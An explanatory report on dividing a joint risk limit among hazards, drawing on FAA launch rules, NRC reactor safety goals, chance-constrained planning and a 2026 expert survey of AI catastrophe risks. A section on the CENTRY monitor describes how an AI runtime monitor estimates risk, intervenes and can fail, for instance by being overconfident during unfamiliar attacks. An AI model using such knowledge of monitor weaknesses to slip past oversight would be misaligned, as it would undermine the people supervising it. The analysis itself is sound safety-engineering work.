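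The FAA had also asked the committee to consider an annual risk budget for the whole industry, with a limit for each mission that depended on its capability, such as how much mass it could carry to orbit. The members did not unanimously agree on any approach. An annual budget would cap the industry's total risk each year, which today's limits do not. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* that the agency expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries a year by 2035. If each just met the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, the total would be one expected casualty a year, and it would rise with the number of flights even if every operator complied.

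In November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to its commercial launch safety rules, which are open for comment until December 9 (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). None would alter the total. They concern single events that could injure several people. Part 450 requires separate protection against such events, which the total alone cannot provide because a limit on expected harm gives large accidents no extra weight. For vehicles that fall from orbit uncontrolled, operators could show that the vehicle would break up enough that one event would be unlikely to cause multiple casualties, instead of calculating the expected casualties if it failed. The FAA plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027.

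## How nuclear regulators add up risks known with unequal confidence

Launch analysts had to reconcile three models before they could add up the risks from debris, toxic release and blast. Nuclear engineers have a harder version of this problem. They know from decades of records how often pumps and valves fail, but for rare earthquakes they depend on theories that seismologists still dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nevertheless compares the sum of all such risks with a single number.

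### From the neighbours' risk to limits on the reactor

The NRC began work on numerical safety goals after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. It settled on two in 1986, as Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 puts these ceilings at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person per year for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fatal cancer.

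To check either goal directly, an analyst must trace an accident from the reactor to the radiation's effects on people nearby. The NRC therefore uses two simpler limits as proxies. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation (10⁻⁴ per reactor-year). A large early release, meaning one that could kill people nearby before they can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ per reactor-year).

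NRC staff derived the release limit from the prompt-death goal, using existing risk studies to estimate how rare large early releases had to be to meet it. Dividing the goal, 5 × 10⁻⁷, by the limit, 10⁻⁵, gives 5%, so a plant at the limit meets the goal if a large early release would give the average close neighbour at most a 5% chance of prompt death. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safety had proposed the core-damage figure earlier, in 1980. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than that, given sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures, so it wanted a separate limit on releases.

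The 1986 policy also proposed limiting the frequency of a "large release" to 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. Staff spent years trying to define the term, found that the limit was several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals required, and gave up in 1993. A simple limit derived from a complicated goal can therefore be much too strict even before anyone divides it among hazards.

None of these numbers is a condition for a licence, because in 1990 the commissioners judged risk estimates too uncertain for that. The numbers matter most when an operator wants to change its plant. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers these changes. The NRC will normally consider a change that adds less than 10⁻⁶ to the core-damage frequency, even if nobody has calculated the total. If the change adds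 between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the operator must reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The figures for large early releases are a tenth of these.

### How engineers reach a total

The estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the events that could start an accident and work out which combinations of further failures would let it continue. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its backup generators all fail one time in 1,000 when this happens, and the crew then fails to restore power in time one time in ten. The expected frequency of core damage from that sequence is 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences.

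Analysts do this separately for each group of hazards, such as equipment failures, fires, floods, high winds and earthquakes, because each group needs its own methods and data. But the limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to all the groups combined. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, notes that showing compliance with a safety goal requires a full-scope assessment that combines the risks from every part.

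Accident frequencies for different hazards can be added exactly, because each is an expected number of accidents per year. Expected harm adds the same way. The NRC justifies adding the means for different hazards by saying that the hazards are independent, though means would add even if they weren't. But the estimates being added can err in different directions. Analysts usually start with a rough, pessimistic estimate for each hazard and refine only those that look important, so the smaller estimates tend to stay pessimistic. Other estimates may be too low because the model leaves something out.

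### When one hazard dominates

Here is an invented plant. Frequencies are in core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, so the limit is 10.

| Hazard | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures | 1.0 | Long service records |
| Internal floods | 0.5 | Service records and plant layout |
| Fires | 2.0 | A deliberately pessimistic model |
| High winds | 0.5 | Weather records |
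| Earthquakes | 5.0 | An average over two rival theories |
| Total | 9.0 | |

On one theory, a nearby fault is inactive and earthquakes contribute 1 to the plant's total. On the other, the fault is active and they contribute 41. Experts give the second theory a 10% chance, so their mean contribution is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5. The plant passes with a total of 9, but nobody thinks 9 is the actual frequency. Taking the other entries at face value, the frequency is 5 if the fault is inactive and 45 if it is active.

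Now the operator asks to test some valves less often, which would add 0.5. That increase is large enough for the total to matter, and at 9.5 the plant still passes. If the experts had given the active fault a 15% chance, the earthquake entry would be 7 and the total 11 before the change, so the plant would fail. The decision about the valves would then depend on a disagreement among geologists. It would also depend on the fire model, because replacing the pessimistic 2.0 with a realistic 0.5 would bring the total, including the change, down to 10, exactly at the limit.

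A dominant entry also distorts priorities. Suppose the sequences involving one pump add up to 0.5. The pump accounts for 10% of the risk if the fault is inactive, but only about 6% of the calculated total of 9. The NRC is particularly concerned about this effect on how risks are ranked. An engineer who looked only at the combined figures might neglect the pump because of a fault that is probably inactive.

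Operators may still add such figures, but the NRC wants them to know which hazards contribute most to the total and how realistic each estimate is, and to explain this when the result comes near a limit. An operator may argue that a high total reflects pessimistic modelling, but it must also look for reasonable assumptions that would make the result worse, and either test them or explain why they do not apply. This second requirement matters because an operator over the limit has an incentive to look only for pessimism in its estimates. The NRC admits that the process is "somewhat subjective" and treats the limits as approximate.

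This is a good reason to publish the parts with the total. A plant whose total is 9 because of worn-out pumps needs new pumps, while the plant in the table first needs a better survey of the fault. If the survey finds that the fault is inactive, only readers with the table can correct the total. An AI regulator who added a measured failure rate for a misuse filter to a guess about loss of control would have the same reason to publish the parts, because the total would mostly reflect the guess.

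In 1985 the advisory committee supported a principle that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of any objective. This would have capped each hazard within the joint limit, similar to the conditions on the 2015 Falcon 9 waiver. The plant in the example would have failed, because earthquakes take up half the limit. However, the commissioners adopted only the two health goals as numerical objectives in 1986.

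### Means and percentiles

The NRC compares means with its limits, partly because it developed the limits for that comparison. A regulator could instead require 95% confidence that the true frequency is below the limit, which means comparing the 95th percentile with the limit. The plant in the table passes the NRC's test but would fail this one, because there is a 10% chance that its total is 45.

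The percentile test can be more lenient than the mean test. If the fault has a 4% chance of being active and would then contribute 300, the mean total rises to about 17 and fails. The 95th percentile is only 5, because the bad case falls within the worst 5% of outcomes, which the test leaves out. This is a serious weakness for catastrophic risks, where much of the danger may lie in theories that are unlikely to be true.

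Percentiles also can't be added across hazards. If two hazards each have an independent 4% chance of being far worse than expected, each looks acceptable at the 95th percentile. But there is a 7.8% chance that at least one is far worse, so the pair does not look acceptable at that percentile. A regulator who checked confidence one hazard at a time would miss this.

Multiplying mean probabilities understates the risk of joint failure when both means come from the same uncertain figure. Suppose two identical pumps share a failure probability that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The mean is 1%, and squaring it suggests that both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if one pump is unreliable, so is the other, so analysts should average the two squares instead, which gives 1.8 in 10,000. This is true even if the pumps fail independently once their true failure probability is fixed.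 Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this the state-of-knowledge correlation and discuss it in an appendix to the NRC report NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*.

Drouin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty: about the numbers in a model (parameter uncertainty), about whether it is the right model (model uncertainty), and about what the analysis leaves out (completeness uncertainty). The NRC considers mean values adequate for dealing with parameter uncertainty. Analysts can sometimes treat model uncertainty the same way, for example by weighting rival earthquake theories, but often they cannot. Means do not account for completeness uncertainty, because they leave out any hazard that nobody has analysed.

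### Hazards missing from the sum

Some omissions are deliberate. The 1983 version of the safety goals excluded sabotage because, the NRC said, there was no basis for measuring the risk. Others reflect the limits of the method, which cannot yet quantify the effect of a badly run organisation. An operator whose assessment omits a known hazard can extend the assessment, accept a stricter limit, or argue that the missing part is too small to affect the decision. The closer the calculated total is to the limit, the more convincing that argument has to be. The US electricity industry's research institute, EPRI (2026), says that incompleteness should be worked on but is not a reason to delay decisions.

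The NRC relies on defence in depth to protect against hazards that nobody has thought of. This means having several layers of protection that do not all depend on one another. A containment building, for example, helps no matter what damaged the core. If it holds nine times in ten, it cuts the rate of releases from unlisted accidents tenfold, and nobody has to estimate how common those accidents are. Operators must therefore show that a change does not weaken several barriers at once, create a new common cause of failure or make human error more likely, even when the calculated risk hardly changes. They must also keep safety margins so that the plant can tolerate some error in the analysis and data. The NRC allows only small increases in risk, partly because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

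The tenfold reduction holds only if whatever damages the core does not also damage the containment, so it does not apply to an unlisted hazard that breaks both.

### Several reactors on one site

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and damaged the cores of three reactors (Miura, Soga and Higo, 2024, *Proposal of an evaluation framework for seismic level 1 multi-unit PRA*). Most risk assessments had treated each reactor as if it stood alone. *On The Issue of Integrated Risk* (2011) complains that analysts had "largely ignored" accidents involving several reactors in the assessments that support most risk-informed applications (decisions that draw on risk estimates).

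The NRC's limits on core damage and releases apply to each reactor, so they don't cap the total for a site. Kim reports that each of South Korea's four nuclear sites was expected to hold six to ten reactors. If ten reactors at one site each just met the core-damage limit, the site would average one core-damage accident per 1,000 years.

A common cause such as a tsunami can concentrate the same expected number of damaged cores in fewer, larger accidents. Each reactor's own assessment is the same whether the reactors fail together or separately. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments* describes how simultaneous accidents can strain shared equipment and emergency resources. An assessment that assumes help from the reactor next door may therefore underestimate the risk even for a single reactor.

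Since Fukushima, the NRC has carried out a risk assessment of an entire site, including two reactors, their spent fuel pools and a dry storage facility. The NRC says the assessment could help it better compare plant risk with its safety goals and develop new methods for analyzing accidents that involve several reactors. EPRI has developed an approach that takes less work, because it starts from existing single-reactor studies and adds detail only where a decision needs it. Assessing the risk of a whole site is becoming more pressing as new designs group small reactors around shared services. Jonathan Evans, who heads the NRC's risk assessment branch, told a recent agency conference that multi-unit risk continues to shape the agency's thinking about site safety, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

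Fukushima also exposed a gap in the goals, which cover deaths but not contaminated land. NRC staff offered the commissioners the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage, but in 2013 the commissioners chose only to update the agency's cost-benefit guidance.

### The revisions of 2026

As of mid-2025, the NRC had not changed its safety goal policy since 1986, but it is now rewriting many related rules. In July 2026 its advisers reviewed the *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), part of what they call a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, the proposal would give operators more flexible options that use risk estimates.

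In June 2026, a new guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took effect. It accepts an industry method as an alternative to the NRC's usual criteria for which plant changes operators may make without prior approval, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. The 2018 guide is stricter about decisions that operators approve themselves. A result over the limit counts as a failure, and an operator that considers the estimates pessimistic has to make that argument to the NRC.

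## Dividing a failure budget by calculation, in path planning and AI monitoring

Regulators of aircraft, rocket launches and reactors go decades without revising their limits, but engineers who plan routes for robots and spacecraft can recalculate each hazard's share of the failure budget for every trip. They can do this because a computer can calculate how a little more or less risk at each point would change the route.

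Suppose an underwater vehicle must pass ten rocks with at most a 1% total chance of hitting any of them. Its true position differs from the planned one by a random Gaussian (bell-curve) error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The planned clearance from a rock then determines the chance of hitting it. A clearance of 2.33 metres gives a 1% chance, 3.09 metres gives 0.1%, and 4 metres gives about 0.003%.

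An equal split allows a 0.1% risk per rock, so the planner must stay at least 3.09 metres from every one. Suppose the best route under this rule stays at least 4 metres from eight of the rocks. Those eight then contribute at most 0.025% risk in total, although 0.8% was set aside for them. The other two stand at a bend, where the route runs exactly 3.09 metres from each and the vehicle would save time by cutting closer.

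### Moving unused risk

In 2008 Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed iterative risk allocation for such cases. The planner starts by splitting the allowed risk equally among the rocks and finds the best route. Wherever the route takes less risk at a rock than that rock's share allows, the planner lowers the share to just above the risk taken. It divides the freed risk among the rocks that limit the route, finds the best route again, and repeats until the route stops improving.

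In the example, the first round frees nearly 0.8 percentage points. Each of the two rocks at the bend has its share raised from 0.1% to almost 0.49%, which reduces the required clearance from 3.09 metres to about 2.6. The new route may pass closer to a third rock, whose share must then be raised again, so one round is not always enough. The shares add up to 1% throughout, so the union bound still guarantees the joint limit. No round can make the route worse, because the old route satisfies the new shares.

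However, the method can miss a much better route. Suppose the shortest route passes through a 5.5-metre gap between two other rocks. Under an equal split, the vehicle needs 3.09 metres on each side, or about 6.2 metres in total, so the first route goes around the rocks. Both rocks are then far from the route, so the planner takes away most of their budget. If it had given them 0.49% each instead, the vehicle would have needed only 5.2 metres and could have gone through.

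Lars Blackmore and Ono later showed that a computer can choose the route and the shares in one calculation, once the planner has settled which side of each rock to pass. The result then no longer depends on the starting split, but the planner still has to compare the different ways around the rocks.

### The best shares

Iterative allocation moves only risk that the current plan leaves unused. If the plan already uses every share fully, the method changes nothing, even when the shares are badly set.

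For example, suppose a developer must show by testing that a safeguard's failure rate is below its share εᵢ. If the true failure rate were εᵢ, the safeguard would pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − εᵢ)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%, which takes about 3/εᵢ tests without a failure. Halving the share therefore doubles the testing cost, and a larger share always saves money, so no share is ever slack.

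Suppose three hazards have costs of this form, kᵢ/εᵢ, with k = (100, 1, 1). The first might need human experts at $100 a test, while automated tests of the other two cost $1 each. Under an equal split of a total ε, each share is ε/3 and the total cost is

100/(ε/3) + 1/(ε/3) + 1/(ε/3) = 306/ε.

This is wasteful because the last bit of risk removed is so much dearer for the first hazard than for the others. When a share grows slightly, its cost falls at a rate of kᵢ/εᵢ². At the equal split that rate is 900/ε² for the first hazard and 9/ε² for each of the others. Shifting a little permitted risk to the first hazard therefore saves 100 times what it costs elsewhere. The shifting should go on until the last unit of risk removed costs the same for every hazard, that is, until kᵢ/εᵢ² is equal for all three. The best shares are thus proportional to the square roots of the kᵢ, here 10, 1 and 1. They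 come to 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12 of the total, and the cost is

120/ε + 12/ε + 12/ε = 144/ε,

which is less than half the cost of the equal split.

The table gives the testing bill for a total limit of 1%, at three tests for each unit of 1/εᵢ.

| How the shares are set | First hazard | Each of the others | Total cost | Testing bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.33% | 0.33% | 306/ε | $91,800 |
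| In proportion to k | 0.98% | 0.0098% | 306/ε | $91,800 |
| Best shares | 0.83% | 0.083% | 144/ε | $43,200 |
| Best shares if k₁ were 25 | 0.71% | 0.14% | 154/ε | $46,200 |

Sharing the budget in proportion to cost is exactly as expensive as the equal split, because it leaves so little for the two cheap hazards that they become expensive too. In the last row, a regulator who underestimates the first hazard's cost by a factor of four pays only 7% more than the minimum. But a regulator who got the hazards in the wrong order and gave the largest share to the second would pay about $364,000, four times as much as under the equal split. Unequal shares are therefore worth using when someone knows, even roughly, which hazard is the expensive one. Otherwise, the equal split is a reasonable defence against a bad guess.

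An AI developer usually knows its own costs better than a regulator does. A pooled limit, like the one the FAA adopted for launches, lets the developer find the best way to divide the risk among hazards. But the developer may find it cheapest to assign most of the risk to the hazard that outsiders are least able to check.

The square-root rule holds only for costs of this form, but the principle of equal marginal costs applies more widely. The principle still requires that each hazard's cost fall smoothly as its share of the failure budget grows, and that the cost depend only on that share. Many AI safeguards don't meet these conditions. For example, a developer either keeps a model's weights on an isolated network or doesn't, and isolating them reduces several hazards at once. The developer then has to compare packages of safeguards instead of adjusting shares one at a time.

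### What the best shares leave behind

The union bound overestimates the total probability of failure when failures overlap, and even the best division of the failure budget cannot correct this. The overestimate can be large when the probabilities themselves are uncertain.

A formula in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) shows why. A Wasserstein ball is the set of all probability distributions within a chosen distance, θ, of the historical data. Each distribution in the set can be pictured as the data with some records moved, where the distance moved, averaged over all records, is at most θ. A plan has a failure probability of at most ε under every distribution in the set if moving a fraction ε of the records into failure would require an average distance of at least θ.

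Suppose there are 300 records, three requirements and a joint failure limit of 1%, and every record is the same distance d from failing each requirement. Under the joint limit, moving three records into failure must take at least the permitted average movement θ, so 3d/300 ≥ θ and d must be at least 100θ. An equal split allows each requirement a third of a percent, or one record, so d/300 ≥ θ and d must be at least 300θ. The split therefore triples the required safety margin. No other split would do better, because the three requirements are identical. With ten such requirements, the margin would be ten times as large as necessary.

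Chen and colleagues (2022) also discuss a common alternative to splitting the budget, which is to limit conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst ε of cases. If that average is within the safety limit, fewer than ε of cases can violate the limit. Earlier researchers had found that this method can beat the best possible split for sets of distributions described by their means and variances. Over Wasserstein balls, neither method is always better.

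These results show what can happen, and *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* measures the size of the loss in more ordinary problems. Its main experiments cover three kinds of planning problem: packing items into limited space, pairing items, and finding a shortest path. Three to ten requirements had to all hold at once with a probability of 90%, 95% or 99%, under Gaussian noise. One of the methods splits the joint limit and then handles each requirement exactly, so any excess caution comes from the split.

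That method met the joint limit in every case, but its plans were worth 1.6% to 7.5% less on average than the best known safe plan, depending on the setting. The experiment put splitting at a disadvantage because the same random disturbances affected all the requirements, so they tended to fail together, and the union bound counts such overlaps several times. The method also used one safety factor for all requirements, so dividing the failure budget better among them might have recovered some of the lost value.

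The loss is only a few percent, even with such a crude bound, because extreme errors are very rare under a bell curve. The underwater vehicle needed 2.33 metres of clearance for a 1% risk and 3.09 metres for 0.1%, so a limit ten times stricter required only a third more clearance. In the testing example, the same tightening costs ten times as much. An AI developer's loss from splitting the budget would therefore depend mostly on how steeply the cost of safety rises as the permitted risk falls, which nobody has measured for most catastrophic hazards.

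A second experiment seems to show a far greater loss from splitting the limit equally, though much of it has another cause. Lam and Li (2019), in *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data*, looked for plans with at most a 5% chance of breaking any of three requirements, using only 80 data points. Over 1,000 repetitions, plans made by splitting the 5% equally among the requirements failed 0.03% of the time on average. Plans from one of their own methods, which does not split the limit, failed 0.12% of the time and were worth about 3% more. In a variant with five requirements and 200 data points, the split method's average failure rate rounded to zero, and the unsplit method's plans were worth about 16% more.

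The split can explain only part of the excess caution, though Lam and Li think it is the likely reason. An equal split of 5% gives each requirement 1.67%, and a plan that fully used even one of those shares would fail at least 1.67% of the time, more than 50 times the observed rate. The rest must come from the shortage of data. The method had to estimate 30 unknown averages from 80 data points and guard against errors in all of them. With a single requirement and ten unknown averages, the same approach failed 1.8% of the time and gave better plans than the two alternatives. AI regulators would also be short of data, so they should expect uncertainty about each probability to cause more excess caution than dividing the budget does.

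### Avoiding the split

A planner can avoid these losses by working with the joint limit directly, for example by limiting only the worst violation. In the formula for Wasserstein balls, the planner measures each record's distance to the nearest failure of any requirement, then applies a single limit.

The calculation becomes harder because the records closest to failure change with the plan. Chen and colleagues handle this with a yes-or-no variable for every record, marking whether the plan already fails there. With 100 records there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Good software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Splitting the failure budget replaces this problem with several simpler ones, which is why planners accept the drawbacks of a split.

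Another method is sampling, in which the planner draws many random scenarios and looks for the best plan that satisfies every requirement in all of them. A scenario in which three requirements fail counts only once, so the planner doesn't need to correct for overlap. Lam and Li give the number of scenarios needed when each one allows a convex set of plans (roughly, a set with no gaps or dents). For a plan with ten adjustable quantities and a 5% limit, 371 scenarios are enough for 99% confidence. The number does not depend on how many requirements there are, but it grows with the number of adjustable quantities and in inverse proportion to the limit. At 0.1%, the same plan would need nearly 19,000 scenarios.

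Requiring success in every scenario can be too strict. A planner with 1,000 scenarios and a 1% limit could let the plan fail in ten of them, but a computer then has to choose which ten, and the number of combinations is again enormous. It also tends to choose the ten that most improve the plan's results when ignored, so the plan fits the sample better than it fits real conditions. In *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, this approach usually reached its one-hour time limit on the two larger sizes of packing problem. At the 99% level, none of its 40 plans for those problems met the requirement when tested on fresh scenarios.

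The same paper proposes a method that generates 1,000 candidate plans by solving small problems that take little computation, then tests each plan on a million new scenarios. A cautious version met the joint limit in every main experiment and came within 0.64% of the best known value. This version uses a union bound of its own. To be 95% confident in the chosen plan, it in effect divides the remaining 5% equally among the 1,000 candidates. This raises the pass mark by only 0.22 percentage points, from 99% to 99.22% of scenarios, because the margin needed grows very slowly with the number of candidates. An equal split into 1,000 parts can therefore require only a small margin when tests take almost no computation. But the same margin would be useless for a limit of one in a million, since 0.22% is more than 2,000 times as large.

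These methods all need either a realistic simulator or many relevant records. They could help set the thresholds of a misuse filter that handles thousands of requests a day, but they can't give the probability of a war or a pandemic that nobody knows how to simulate.

### A joint limit on a running AI system

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies a joint constraint to an AI system after its release. It proposes a monitor that has access only to the system's inputs and outputs, and uses them to estimate separately the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. When an estimate is too high, the monitor intervenes, for example by cutting off an unreliable data source, limiting computing power or requiring human approval for some actions.

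Each component has its own risk budget, a cap on the expected harm attributed to it. The joint constraint requires all three components to stay within budget at each of the next T time steps, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. So δ is the maximum allowed chance that the system becomes riskier than intended at some point in the period. This differs from the chance of a catastrophe, because one could happen even if every component stays within budget, and exceeding a budget doesn't always lead to one.

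With separate budgets for the components, a system fails if its data risk is slightly over budget, even if its total risk is far below the sum of the three budgets. A launch could once fail on its debris risk alone in the same way.

There are 3T ways to violate the constraint, one for each component at each step. Banerjee and Raju use the union bound to divide δ among them, and offer an equal split of δ/(3T) for cases where there is no good reason to favour one component or step. With δ = 1% and daily steps for a year, each share is

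0.01 ÷ (3 × 365) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶,

or about nine in a million.

A shorter period gives larger shares but a weaker guarantee. Over a week, each share would be about 0.05%. However, if the chance of a violation is 1% each week and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one violation over a year is 41%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee depends on two demanding conditions. First, the monitor must estimate the probability of each future violation, and its estimates must never be too low by more than a known error. The monitor must subtract that error from the share, which is about nine in a million. If its estimates can be too low by five in a million, it must keep each estimated probability below about four in a million. If the error is larger than nine in a million, no estimate can be low enough. Even a remarkably good forecaster, whose probabilities were always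 within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, would be more than 100 times too inaccurate.

The condition applies to every history of inputs and outputs that the monitor might observe, so estimates that are right only on average are not enough. A monitor fails the condition if it is accurate on ordinary days but overconfident during an unfamiliar kind of attack, when the guarantee would matter most.

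Second, there must always be an available intervention that brings every estimated probability below its share. Switching the system off might do this, but the people relying on it may not accept that, and some harms continue after a shutdown. Banerjee and Raju say that neither condition holds automatically and that each deployment would need evidence for both.

Their worked example does not test these conditions. In it, an AI assistant tells a clinician that two medications need no special review when taken together. The monitor had predicted only a 4% chance of such a confident answer with no source cited, so it flags the exchange. It then gives the data component a risk rating of 0.977, far above the threshold of 0.3, while the ratings for hardware and the model stay low. The monitor disables a poor-quality source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give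 a confident answer. The predicted data rating falls to about 0.02.

Banerjee and Raju chose all the inputs to this calculation for illustration, including the rule that links the intervention to the lower rating. The example shows how the parts of the monitor fit together, but it does not calculate the probability that a component exceeds its budget or compare such a probability with a share of δ. The ratings instead measure the probability that a hidden quantity in the model is above zero. Banerjee and Raju have not yet run the framework on a large AI system or a standard benchmark.

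### Testing a share of nine in a million

A developer could try to check one share directly by running trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below that share takes about three divided by the share, or roughly 330,000 independent trials without a violation. At one trial a day, that would take about 900 years. Running 900 copies of the system for a year would give the same number of trials, but they would be independent only if the copies did not share flaws or attackers. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 520,000 trials.

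Even counting violations would be difficult, because nobody can observe component risks directly. The monitor infers them, so a tester would need an independent way to tell when a budget had been exceeded. Banerjee and Raju suggest deliberately worsening one component, for example by degrading the data, and checking that its rating rises while the others stay fairly steady. They also recommend comparing estimated probabilities with audited outcomes where these exist. The first test could show that the monitor identifies the right component, but neither test is likely to confirm a probability of nine in a million without a vast number of cases.

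This share may be much smaller than necessary. CENTRY assumes that component risks change slowly, so a budget exceeded one day will often still be exceeded the next. If violations typically last 30 days, the union bound counts each one about 30 times, and the equal split is about 30 times too strict. Counting only the first violation in the year avoids this. The first violation can fall on only one day, so its daily probabilities add up exactly to the chance of any violation. The average daily allowance for the whole system would then be 1% ÷ 365, or about 27 in a million, however long violations last. That is three times the share for a single component, but checking it would still take about 110,000 trials.

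Aircraft manufacturers must meet even lower failure rates, and they avoid testing these directly by designing aircraft so that a catastrophe requires two independent failures. An AI developer could do the same with two safeguards that each fail 0.3% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail nine times in a million, and the developer can check each safeguard with about 1,000 tests. But the failures may not be independent, because two filters trained on similar data may miss the same attack, and separate tests would not reveal it. To rule out such shared failures by testing alone, the developer would have to run both filters together in about 330,000 trials.

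## Expert estimates for 24 kinds of AI risk

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rest largely on expert judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The researchers did not ask for the chance that at least one of the 24 would cause a catastrophe, which is the probability that a joint limit would cap.

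### How the panel produced its numbers

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited experts through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds.

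The 24 risk domains come from a taxonomy that Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, and others had built from 74 earlier lists. They include loss of privacy, AI-enabled weapons, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the domains they said they knew, and the number claiming expertise in a domain ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each domain, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce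 the risks. The researchers then averaged the experts' percentages for each domain.

The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the five domains with the highest expected severity.

| Domain | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
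| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

The last figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade news site, which also gives 17% for environmental harm under business as usual. Environmental harm is missing from the table, despite its higher chance of catastrophe, because expected severity accounts for all five levels of harm. The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They do not show how much the experts disagreed or how wrong the panel as a whole might be.

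### What the figures say about the total

Suppose that 18 domains stood at exactly 10% each, and ignore the other six. If catastrophes in all 18 always came together, the chance of at least one would be 10%. If the domains were independent, it would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If 18 domains each have a 10% chance of a catastrophe, an average of 1.8 domains would have one. The union bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 18 × 10% = 180%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

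The real averages are not all 10%, and the highest is 21.5%. If the panel's figures are treated as one consistent set of probabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe under business as usual must therefore be at least 21.5%. For the five domains in the table alone, it would be 63% if the catastrophes were independent and could reach 89.9% if no two ever occurred together.

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that the experts see a high probability of at least one catastrophe, since the study did not assess that probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers also say that nobody should combine the figures into one. They are right that the figures do not determine a total, but the floor of 21.5% still holds. In the University of Queensland's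 *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), co-author Michael Noetel says the experts judged the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI to be at least 10%, which is a cautious reading because it is below that floor.

Another weakness of the 85% figure is that it treats the panel's average as if one person held it. Suppose half the experts put each of the 18 domains at 20% and the other half put each at zero. The average is still 10%. But even if every expert thinks the domains are independent, the first half would put the combined risk at 98% and the second half at zero, for an average of 49%. Disagreement among experts thus works like a common cause, as the rival earthquake theories did in the reactor example. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

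### What a 1% limit would demand

A joint limit of 1%, split equally over 24 domains, allows each about 0.04%. That is 1/240 of 10%, and less than 1/500 of the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. An equal split would also give exposure to toxic content the same share as weapons and cyberattacks, although one panellist thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years.

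However, a better division of the 1% would not change the conclusion. The estimated risk from dangerous capabilities alone is 21 times the whole limit, or 12 times with pragmatic mitigations, so a regulator who accepted these estimates would know that the world was over the limit without adding up the risks. The division would matter only if the estimates fell to near 1%.

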